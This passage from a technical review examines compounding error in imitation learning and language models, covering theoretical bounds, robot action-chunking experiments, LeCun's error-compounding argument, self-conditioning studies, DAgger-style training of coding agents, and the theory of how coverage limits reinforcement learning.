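The result depends only on the policy that training produces, so it also applies to offline RL on the same recordings. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behavior cloning avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. A learner that knew the dynamics could also avoid it by ruling out the policies that make the system unstable.

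Action chunking, or committing to several actions at a time, also helps. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) showed that long enough chunks keep the learned policy stable, provided the system is stable without correction. They also analyzed adding noise to some of the expert's runs, which supplies the kind of off-course examples that Pomerleau created by shifting camera images. For systems that are unstable without correction and have enough dimensions, Simchowitz and colleagues proved error growth of at least 2ᴴ, again up to a ceiling, for every method that learns only from recordings.

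Many robot models now convert each continuous action into one of a fixed set of tokens, so the logarithmic-loss theory is relevant again. Rounding adds an error that more data can't remove. Cao and Xie proved that the effect of this error grows only polynomially with H if the dynamics are stable and the policy's action probabilities change gradually from state to state. Dividing each action into evenly spaced bins is safer than using a learned code, which can have a small average error on the demonstrations and still cause a large loss when the policy runs.

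### Experts the learner cannot match

Foster and colleagues assume that the expert is one of the policies in Π. When it isn't, the problem is *misspecified*. A model of limited size can't reproduce the distribution of all the text on the internet, and a small student can't exactly match a much larger teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask instead whether the learner can come close to the best policy available:

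$$D^2(\text{learner}) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi) + \text{an error that vanishes with more data}$$

For the logarithmic loss they proved that C grows in proportion to H, even when no policy gives extremely low probabilities.

For example, suppose two candidate models write 1,000-token responses. Model A matches the expert exactly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives each demonstrated token half the probability that the expert does. Its average excess loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × log 2, or about 6.9 per response. Model B is slightly wrong everywhere, with an excess loss of 0.005 per token, or 5 per response. Training selects B because its loss is lower, even though A can fall short of the expert on at most 1% of prompts and B's small errors add up over 1,000 tokens to a distribution quite unlike the expert's.

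When the total reward is at most 1, the bound on the loss in reward scales with the square root of C. If the best available policy has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert, the bound is roughly 0.01 when C = 1 and 0.1 when C = 100.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that C can still be proportional to H for any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, whichever loss it uses. This wider result has limited practical importance, because in their construction the best policy's squared distance from the expert is only 2⁻ᴴ, and H times that is still negligible. A method that compares the probabilities of whole sequences can keep C constant, but it requires a search over pairs of policies that is impractical for large models. They also showed that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can keep C constant as H grows, even for a simple family of models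 with fixed features.

Misspecification can't fully explain errors in language models. Sriraman and colleagues point to students that share their teacher's architecture, and so could in principle match it, but still learn better from on-policy distillation than from SFT. They suggest that the teacher's occasional random mistakes are responsible. In their model, the expert makes a random mistake with probability η at each step, and the learner has to match the reward the expert would earn without mistakes. The number of recorded demonstrations needed can then be proportional to (1 − η)⁻ᴴ, even if the learner is given an exact description of the noise.

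With η = 0.01 and H = 1,000, that factor is about 23,000. Only about one recorded run in 23,000 is free of slips, so the data contains few examples of the later stages of a clean run. If the learner instead produces the runs and the noisy expert advises on each state, the number of runs needed grows only as H², because the learner can reach the clean states by itself and the expert's advice in those states is right 99% of the time.

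### Which result fits a language model

In the table, N is the number of demonstrations or interactive runs. The rates leave out constants and logarithms of N.

| Assumptions | Growth with the horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Few states, separate rule at each step, unknown dynamics | \|S\|H²/N | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| The same, with known dynamics | \|S\|H^{3/2}/N | Rajaraman and colleagues |
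| Few states, recoverable task, expert answers queries | μ\|S\|H/N | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Logarithmic loss, Π contains a deterministic expert, shared parameters, reward up to 1 per step | H log\|Π\|/N | Foster and colleagues |
| The same, with total reward of at most 1 | log\|Π\|/N, no growth | Foster and colleagues |
| The same, with an expert who varies | √(log\|Π\|/N), no growth | Foster and colleagues |
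| Continuous actions, unknown stable dynamics, smooth and simple policy | At least 1.05ᴴ times the training error, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Logarithmic loss, Π does not contain the expert | Squared distance up to H times the best available | Rohatgi and colleagues |
| Recordings of an expert with random slips | Demonstrations needed grow as (1 − η)⁻ᴴ | Sriraman and colleagues |

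A language model that writes solutions for a checker appears to belong in the sixth row. Its actions are discrete, it trains on the logarithmic loss, one set of parameters produces every token, and the total reward is at most 1. People write solutions differently, which slows learning but doesn't make the bound depend on the horizon again. If this is the right row, errors don't compound in the sense of the quadratic bound, and a developer can reduce the reward lost through imitation by collecting more demonstrations.

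One objection is that log|Π| is enormous for real networks. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each could be any of 2^{112 billion} policies, and even the faster deterministic bound would need more than 150 billion demonstrations before it ruled anything out. For such models, the theorem describes how the loss scales but gives no useful estimate of its size. The data can tell apart far fewer policies, but that number may depend on the horizon. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), which studies language models that work through a computer's command line, counts two policies as one if they behave alike on every history up to length H. Longer histories reveal more differences, so this effective number grows with H, and so does the amount of data needed to choose a good policy.

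The larger disagreement is over what to assume about the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues mention Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that error growth is a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction. Foster's theorem is a counterexample to the general claim, but only when the model can represent its expert and the expert's behavior is worth matching. SFT on many consistent solutions by one strong author nearly meets both conditions. Distilling a large teacher into a small student fits the misspecified row better, and human text with many mistakes fits the noisy row. In these two cases, how much the horizon matters depends on how far the expert is from the nearest policy the model can represent, and on how often the expert makes mistakes. Both are hard to measure for ordinary text, because nobody has an error-free version of the writers to compare with.

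## Experiments on compounding error in robots, games and language models

In a simulation, the expert can be another neural network, so researchers can run the expert and the learner as often as they like and measure how much less reward the learner earns. Foster and colleagues tested their theorem this way on four tasks. For each task, they recorded the expert, trained a new network of the same design on the recordings, and repeated this for different horizons. Because the designs matched, the learner could in principle reproduce its expert exactly, which is a condition of the theorem.

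### Lengthening the task

Two of the four tasks, Walker2d and BeamRider, stay equally hard however long they last. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks to the right by moving its joints, and BeamRider is an Atari game in which the player scores by destroying enemies. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the expert earned about the same total at every length. With this scaling, the quadratic bound allows the loss to rise tenfold between 50 and 500 steps if the error rate stays fixed. The measured loss barely changed in Walker2d. It fell in BeamRider, probably because a longer recording contains more examples of the same skill. Walker2d has continuous actions, so its result shows that the exponential growth Simchowitz and colleagues proved possible in such systems is not inevitable.

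The loss did grow in the other two tasks. In one, a small language task, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) received a string of opening and closing brackets of three kinds and had to close any left open in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the loss rose clearly as the required ending got longer. In the other task, a car had to dodge obstacles on the way to a goal, and the loss rose slightly.

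Foster and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. A longer string of brackets needs a more complicated policy, and under the theorem the loss can grow with the complexity of the policies being considered. As evidence, they estimated complexity roughly by multiplying together the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices. This product rose with the horizon much more for brackets than for the car. The explanation is plausible, but the fact that a rough measure rises along with the loss doesn't rule out some contribution from drift. The bracket task is also the closest of the four to ordinary writing, where longer problems tend to be harder.

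The same experiments show how well error on held-out demonstrations predicts a learner's performance. In the racing game that Ross and colleagues used, this error did not predict that the kart would fall off the track. In Walker2d, with 500 recordings of 500 steps each, held-out logarithmic loss predicted the learner's reward well. Squared error predicted it less well, and some policies with nearly the same held-out error earned quite different rewards.

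### Shaking the expert

Foster and colleagues varied the horizon and kept the type of data the same. Zhang and colleagues instead fixed the horizon at 300 steps and varied what the demonstrations contained, using two simulated bodies, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The experts were policies that other developers had trained with RL.

In half of the recorded runs, random noise disturbed each of the expert's actions. The recording kept the action the expert had intended, so the data included the right response to being slightly off course. At the highest setting for HalfCheetah, the noise shifted each of the six motor commands by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The comparison methods were plain behavior cloning, DAgger, and DART. DART also adds noise to the expert's actions, but adjusts it over several rounds to resemble the learner's errors. DAgger and DART received the same number of expert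 runs, split into five rounds.

On HalfCheetah, enough noise improved the learner substantially and matched both interactive methods, even though the researchers collected all the data at once and never ran the learner during training. On Humanoid, noise was more reliable than the interactive methods. DAgger sometimes did worse there because the early learner performed badly, and DART sometimes did worse because its noise was too aggressive. A humanoid falls over if the noise is too strong, so the researchers capped it at a level where the recordings still had about 80% of their possible length.

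This is good evidence that missing states cause losses in imitation, because the expert and the number of runs were the same as in plain cloning and the main change was which states the recordings covered. Label quality also mattered, since performance collapsed when the researchers recorded the disturbed action instead of the intended one. These findings are consistent with Foster's result for Walker2d, because a learner that lacks recovery examples can lose a lot of reward without losing disproportionately more on longer tasks.

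Zhang and colleagues also built a version of the system that Simchowitz and colleagues used in their proof. They trained policies on 100 expert runs of 64 steps until the training error was below one in a million. A policy that chose one action at a time still drifted away from the expert exponentially fast. Policies that chose several actions before observing the state again drifted far less.

### Why robots commit to several actions at once

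Most current robot policies use action chunking, so they carry out several predicted actions without checking their cameras in between. This seems odd, because a robot that checks more often should be able to correct mistakes sooner. One common explanation is that fewer decisions mean fewer chances for errors to compound.

Zhang and colleagues supported that explanation with a simulated tool-hanging task, in which executing a few actions at a time greatly improved success. A lack of information couldn't explain the improvement, because the expert's actions depended only on the current state, which the learner could observe in full. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action did not bring the same benefit. On HalfCheetah, which has no low-level controller to keep it stable between decisions, executing a few actions at a time made performance much worse.

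In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) favor a different explanation. A human demonstrator remembers what happened earlier, while a typical robot policy sees only the last one or two camera frames. If the human pauses for a second before inserting a part, the policy can't tell how long it has been pausing and may hover forever. Committing to a longer sequence of actions gets it past the pause.

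Their main test used a simulated assembly task in which a robot picks up a table leg, inserts it into a tabletop and screws it in. They wrote two automatic experts. One was memoryless and chose its actions from only the current and previous frames, which were all the learner could see. The other followed hidden plans, paused for up to 16 steps and tended to realign the leg several times. The learner always predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before looking again. Executing a single action worked best when it copied the memoryless expert, but an intermediate number worked best when it copied the other expert or a human. Results for human and memoryless experts differed in the same way on three other simulated tasks.

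Zeng and colleagues then tried to reduce drift directly with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person decides when the expert takes over. If chunking helps mainly by limiting drift, reducing drift should help most when the policy makes a new observation after every action. For each failed run, a researcher marked where it went wrong, reset the simulation to that point and collected a correction from the expert. Three rounds added 40 corrections each to an initial 200 demonstrations. The best number of actions to execute between observations didn't noticeably change for the expert with hidden habits, but it fell slightly for the memoryless expert.

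Similarly, increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 only slightly favored shorter sequences. With 100, however, even the learner that copied the memoryless expert did best by executing four actions at a time. Drift therefore seems to matter most when data is scarce. The two papers disagree less than it first appears, because Zhang and colleagues used 100 demonstrations in their main tool-hanging test. Zeng and colleagues also suspect that the other team's expert, which succeeded only about 70% of the time, wasn't really memoryless once the team had filtered out its failures.

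A longer memory removed most of the policy's need for chunking. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden habits, policies that took 12 to 20 frames as input and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success. The best two-frame policy executed six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding a paper slip into a tight bag, extending the memory from two frames to eight reduced the best number of actions to execute at a time from eight to two.

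These results concern why chunking works and don't measure how much drift hurts performance overall. The HG-DAgger corrections fixed missed insertions and failed screwing, so drift was causing some failures. They did not stop the robot from endlessly realigning the leg, because the expert's corrections contained the same hidden habits. The DAgger test covered only the assembly task, but it shows that a robot can fail in ways that look like compounding error when its real problem is a lack of memory. A language model has less of this problem because it conditions on all the text so far, or as much as fits in its context window.

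### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

For language models, the best-known claim about error growth comes from Yann LeCun, who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. In slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, lets e be the probability that any given token takes the model outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n$$

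LeCun concludes that models that write one token after another are "doomed" and cannot be fixed without a major redesign. If e is 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 69 tokens. If e is 0.1%, it halves about every 693 tokens, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

The formula describes something milder than compounding error in the usual sense. Its error rate stays constant, and the chance of failure, 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ, is at most ne, the same linear bound that applies to any task that either succeeds or fails. The chance of failure is high because of the length of the answers and the assumption that a single error is fatal.

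Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that can't recover from its errors. LeCun has acknowledged the independence assumption. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, slides from September 2025 add the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

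Independence matters less than it seems to. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token t is the first to leave the set of correct answers, given that every earlier token stayed inside it. The probability of a correct answer is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - e_t)$$

whether or not the errors are independent. This product shrinks exponentially if $e_t$ stays above some fixed level, but it need not do so. Suppose that a 1,000-token solution contains 20 real decisions, each with a 1% chance of error, and that the other tokens follow almost automatically. The solution is then correct about 82% of the time. With a 1% chance of error at every token, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

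The assumption that errors are permanent is harder to defend. The LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that a language model that writes out its reasoning can correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests a simple model of this, in which the text is either on track or off track and can switch between the two. If it goes off track with probability 1% at each step and returns with probability 10%, the chance of being on track approaches 10/11, or about 91%, as the text gets longer. Miranda proposes fitting this model and LeCun's formula to data on success at different text lengths, but reports no results.

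One defense of LeCun's formula is to count toward e only tokens from which no correct answer can follow, which makes errors permanent by definition. Submitting 418 as the final answer then counts toward e, but writing 17 × 4 = 78 doesn't, provided that a solution with a corrected slip is acceptable. Defined this way, e can be far smaller than the rate at which a model makes slips, and it can't be inferred from token-level accuracy. The formula remains true but no longer shows that long answers must fail.

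### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same formula and draw a more hopeful conclusion. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct itself, the longest task it can finish with probability s has a length of about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step can complete 69 steps with a 50% success rate, and one with 99.9% accuracy can complete 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point on short tasks can therefore make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

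They then tested whether accuracy per step really is constant by having models keep a running total. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to many five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to the total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The models were from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had to answer without reasoning first.

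All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues measured this accuracy by checking only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its own previous total, so carrying a wrong total forward can't alone explain the decline.

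Models may become less accurate over many turns because the text has grown long, or because mistakes already in it make further mistakes more likely. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length accounts for some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Since the histories were all the same length, the errors must have caused the additional drop.

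Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no more resistant to earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but their accuracy fell as the number of planted errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. It probably occurs because pretraining trains models to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of text full of arithmetic mistakes contains more mistakes.

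So errors aren't independent, and in this experiment the dependence makes the results worse than LeCun's formula predicts. This effect is also the closest analogue in a language model to the drift that Ross and Bagnell described, because an error puts the model in a state where its error rate is higher. The experimenters produced that state deliberately instead of inferring it from failed runs.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that RL had trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may have trained the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or the models may have avoided the problem by reasoning afresh at each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Other tests give both explanations some support.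 Ordinary models still showed the effect when asked to reason step by step, which suggests that the training matters. But deleting older turns from the history did help them, so ignoring past errors can apparently be enough. Deleting turns works only when the task doesn't depend on the deleted text.

Telling models to check their previous answer worked less well. Gemma3 models improved at first, but their accuracy fell sharply once the checking had used up their context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the check.

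A second experiment gave the models all the words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, couldn't handle even four words, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, handled more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, its error rate would have to be about 0.01% per addition, and even lower per token.

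The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 is especially hard to reconcile with the (1 − e)ⁿ argument. R1 is much more accurate than V3, even though it writes far more tokens before it answers, which would make it less accurate if the error rate per token were fixed. The additional tokens help because they break the calculation into steps that the model can perform reliably. R1 still writes one token after another, so the improvement didn't require the redesign that LeCun thought necessary.

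Keeping a running total is much simpler than real work, where several plans may be correct and mistakes are harder to identify. To look for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of *agents*, language models that carry out tasks in a series of actions. They judged that something similar was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are estimates based on the annotations, and an agent that repeats a bad plan may simply not know a better one. The experiment with planted errors is stronger evidence of cause and effect.

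### Training on the learner's own text

*Exposure bias* is the long-standing name for the mismatch between the text a model trains on and the text it writes. Sinha and colleagues credit Ranzato and colleagues with proposing RL as a remedy in 2015. On-policy distillation and DAgger use a teacher to address the same mismatch.

A result showing that these methods work doesn't always show that they work by reducing drift. For instance, the Qwen3 figures that Thinking Machines quotes compare on-policy distillation with RL. Both methods train the student on its own text, so less drift can't explain why distillation did better. Better explanations are that distillation gives denser feedback and that the teacher provides information the student lacks.

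A comparison with SFT is more informative, because SFT trains on the teacher's states. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) reports one for software agents, which search a codebase, run commands and edit files over many turns to fix a reported problem. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion.

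Their main method is DAgger with the teacher model as the expert, and the student and teacher share control turn by turn. In a second version, named after AggreVaTe, Ross and Bagnell's successor to DAgger, the student works alone on the first part of a task and the teacher finishes it. Both versions need only the teacher's actions, whereas on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

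Li and colleagues compared these methods with three others. SFT used only the teacher's runs that passed the tests. On-policy distillation used runs by the student alone. GRPO used no teacher, only a reward for passing the tests. The final evaluation used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, of which 466 ran in the researchers' setup.

| Training method | 4B student, issues solved | 8B student, issues solved |
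|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style training beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, or about 18 and 17 issues. With 466 issues, each score has a sampling error of about two points, so neither gap would be convincing alone, though seeing it in both students strengthens the evidence. DAgger-style training also came first on 100 held-out issues from the training collection, but by only one issue for one student and three for the other.

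Li and colleagues also measured drift. They had the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and calculated the reverse KL divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's on the text the student produced. This divergence is zero when the two models agree completely. Under SFT it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Under DAgger-style training it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. On 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, the SFT student peaked at 20% and slipped to 19%, while the DAgger-style student kept improving to 26%. This is the pattern to expect if SFT makes the student better in the teacher's states and eventually worse in its own.

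So part of the advantage over SFT, which was 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger, probably comes from less drift. It is unclear how much, because the two methods' training sets differed in more than who produced the states. SFT kept only successful runs, while the DAgger-style data included the teacher's advice in runs that were going badly.

Mismatch in states can't be the whole problem, because on-policy distillation trains entirely on the student's own states and still did worse than DAgger. Switching from SFT to distillation gained only 0.5 points for the smaller student and 2.8 for the larger. Li and colleagues argue that a weak student working alone soon gets stuck, so the teacher ends up giving advice on hopeless runs. When the teacher takes some of the turns, more runs reach the later stages of a task. The early results fit this account. After about 3,000 training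 samples, the DAgger-style student solved 20% of the subset and the distilled student 13%. The original DAgger mixed in the expert's actions for much the same reason.

The two methods also use different losses. DAgger-style training raises the probability of the action the teacher chose, while distillation adjusts the student's own tokens according to the probability the teacher assigns them. A cleaner test would keep the loss and the amount of advice the same and change only which model produces the states. Nie's small experiment on word problems came closer to this, but its tasks were much shorter.

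Li and colleagues also had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, sort the failed attempts by cause. Among submitted patches that didn't solve the issue, 20.3% of the SFT student's had syntax or runtime errors, compared with 15.9% of the DAgger-style student's. Repetitive loops, a natural symptom of drift, accounted for 44.3% of the distilled student's failures to submit anything and 22.7% of the DAgger-style student's. But the distilled student failed to submit in only about 7 of the 466 attempts and the DAgger-style student in about 10, so these percentages reflect two or three runs each.

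GRPO, the only method in the comparison without a teacher, barely changed either student. The comparison was uneven because GRPO trained on 293 selected issues, while the teacher-based methods could draw on 2,338. Still, training on the student's own states was not enough to make GRPO effective. Before training, the students solved only 11.2% and 7.7% of the benchmark, which left RL with few successes to reinforce.

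## What theory says reinforcement learning can add

How much a lack of early successes limits RL depends on which policy the reward ultimately favors and how many samples RL needs to reach it. Theorists have an exact formula for the favored policy, but it settles less of the dispute than it seems to. Most of the useful results concern the number of samples.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

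Suppose RL starts from a model π₀ and pays a penalty for moving away from it. Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, and let β be the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \; - \; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence of π from π₀. To find the maximum, define a policy that multiplies each old probability by an exponential function of the reward:

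$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for the reward gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z. With that expression in place of r, the π₀ terms in the objective cancel, which leaves

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* is the single best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof, which comes from older work. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

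When a checker gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the formula multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which raises a success rate of 1% to 99.6% but a rate of one in a million to only 2.2%. With β = 0.05, the factor is about 485 million, and even the one-in-a-million rate rises to 99.8%. Li and Liu point out that behavior can therefore seem to change suddenly. A rare response becomes more likely than a common one once its reward advantage divided by β exceeds the logarithm of the common response's starting probability divided by the rare one's.

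The probability of every correct response to a question rises by the same factor, so if the starting model uses one valid method fifty times as often as another, the best policy does too. The best policy's success rate is also at least as high as the starting model's on every question. Real training can fall short of this. In *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), more questions lost a verified success after RLVR than gained one. These losses don't follow from the objective, so the likely causes are limited sampling and parameters that many questions share.

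Some developers drop the penalty, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* Without it, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, and the result of training depends on which correct responses the model happens to sample.

### What a model can reach

The exponential factor is always positive, so π\* gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as π₀. This set of responses is called the policy's *support*, and RL with a KL penalty leaves it unchanged.

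This doesn't show that RL can't create abilities, because the support of a language model already contains every string of tokens up to the maximum length. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a probability of 1%, the whole proof is in the support, but its probability is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, too low for any practical amount of sampling to produce it.

Li and Liu therefore replace the support with the *accessible support*, the set of behaviors that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Ordinary sampling regularly produces some of these behaviors, such as following a requested format. Others are in the tail of the distribution and appear only in repeated samples. When RL makes a tail behavior the default, benchmark scores can jump, but Li and Liu still count this as elicitation.

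Li and Liu describe some behaviors as behind a barrier, meaning that the model would have to get through a long series of unlikely intermediate steps to produce them. Search, tools or feedback on partial solutions can help the model through these steps. Li and Liu count the result as creation, but they attribute it to the whole training system, not to the reward alone.

They don't offer a single way to measure accessible support, and the boundary between a tail and a barrier is blurry. A long series of unlikely steps still has a nonzero probability, so any barrier becomes a tail if the budget is large enough. The concept is useful mainly because anyone who claims that RL created an ability must then name the budget at which the ability was missing.

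### Waiting for the first success

GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all fail. If each response succeeds with probability p, this happens to a group of G responses with probability $(1-p)^G$. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that this happens 18.5% of the time when p is 10% and 0.3% when p is 30%. The same formula gives 85% when p is 1% and more than 98% when p is 0.1%.

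*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) defines a threshold success rate below which most groups give no gradient, about 8% for groups of 8 and 1% for groups of 64. Groups that give no gradient are common in practice. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a GRPO run on the MATH problems with groups of 8 and found that 58.8% of the 16,882 training steps had no variation in reward. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in training. These figures include groups in which every response is correct, so part of the rise may come from questions the model had mastered.

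If each response a model samples has probability p of success, the first success takes 1/p samples on average, and a 95% chance of at least one takes about 3/p. When p is one in a million, 3/p is 3 million responses. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 3 billion tokens for one question.

By the same arithmetic, a run of failures is weak evidence that a model can't solve a question. Wang and colleagues note that after 128 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question on each try has more than a one-in-four chance of failing all 128 times.

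*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the term "dead zone" for questions where even a whole group of samples almost never includes a correct solution. It proposes starting the model partway through a reference solution, so that fewer steps remain and some attempts succeed. A longer head start makes the question easier, and the training signal is strongest when about half the attempts succeed. The method requires a written solution for each question, and the model no longer has to find every step by itself.

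### How coverage sets the cost

Waiting for a lucky sample is a crude way to explore, and a cleverer algorithm might avoid it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that in general it can't avoid the cost in computation. They measure the starting model by its *coverage coefficient*:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

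This is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response. With a checker that gives 0 or 1, it is roughly the smaller of 1/p and $e^{1/\beta}$ for the hardest question. It is therefore close to the number of samples the model must draw to find a good response by chance, unless the penalty is so strong that even the best policy rarely produces one.

The theorem distinguishes between the number of times an algorithm requests a reward and the number of responses it samples. In the hardest cases, any algorithm must sample about C responses or request rewards for a sizable fraction of all possible responses. The bound also has a ceiling that depends on β and the number of features in the model. The proof uses a problem with a single hidden good response. An algorithm can search for parameter settings that make this response likely, which takes a number of tries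 that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, or it can sample from the starting model until the response appears.

An algorithm can learn from few rewards even when coverage is poor. Foster and colleagues designed one that samples many responses but obtains a reward mainly when a response differs enough from those it has already scored. This would help a developer whose proof checker is slow or whose human graders are expensive. The algorithm must still sample at least as many responses as coverage requires. The results apply to a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, and they describe worst cases, so they don't show how many samples or rewards any particular training run would need.

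*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies an algorithm closer to those developers use, again training only the last layer. Each question has one correct response, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other. If the starting model gives the correct response probability α, the number of rewards needed to reach an error rate of ε grows as 1/α + 1/ε. But if the starting model does little better than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

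Here, poor coverage increases the number of rewards needed as well as the number of samples. This probably differs from Foster and colleagues' result because failures are less informative here. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a limited number of features, so even a bad response gives information about the good ones. When only one exact response earns any reward, a failure rules out almost nothing.

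Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* that training can avoid part of this sampling requirement as the model improves. If the algorithm trains on all questions alike, the number of samples it needs grows as C/ε, where ε is the target error. If it uses the checker to find the questions that the current model still gets wrong and concentrates on those, the number grows only as C + 1/ε, leaving out logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the model. With C = 1,000 and a target error of 1%, these formulas give 100,000 and 1,100. Coverage then determines how many samples are needed at the start, and this number hardly depends on the final accuracy. However, a model with very poor coverage may never get through this first stage.

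### Where coverage comes from

These theorems take the starting model as given, and that model comes from imitation. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied what kind of coverage next-token prediction produces. They considered *best-of-N* sampling, where a model writes N responses and a checker picks the best. They measured coverage by the share of responses in the training distribution to which the model gives less than about 1/N of their probability in that distribution. They proved that keeping this share small is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. For RL algorithms such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage seems necessary.

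A low prediction error gives only a weak guarantee of good coverage. If a model's predictions are off by 0.002 per token in KL divergence, the error adds up to 2 over 1,000 tokens. By the general formula, getting within 10 percentage points of the best possible success rate then takes about $e^{2/0.1}$, or 485 million, samples. At the same error per token, this number grows exponentially with the length of the response.

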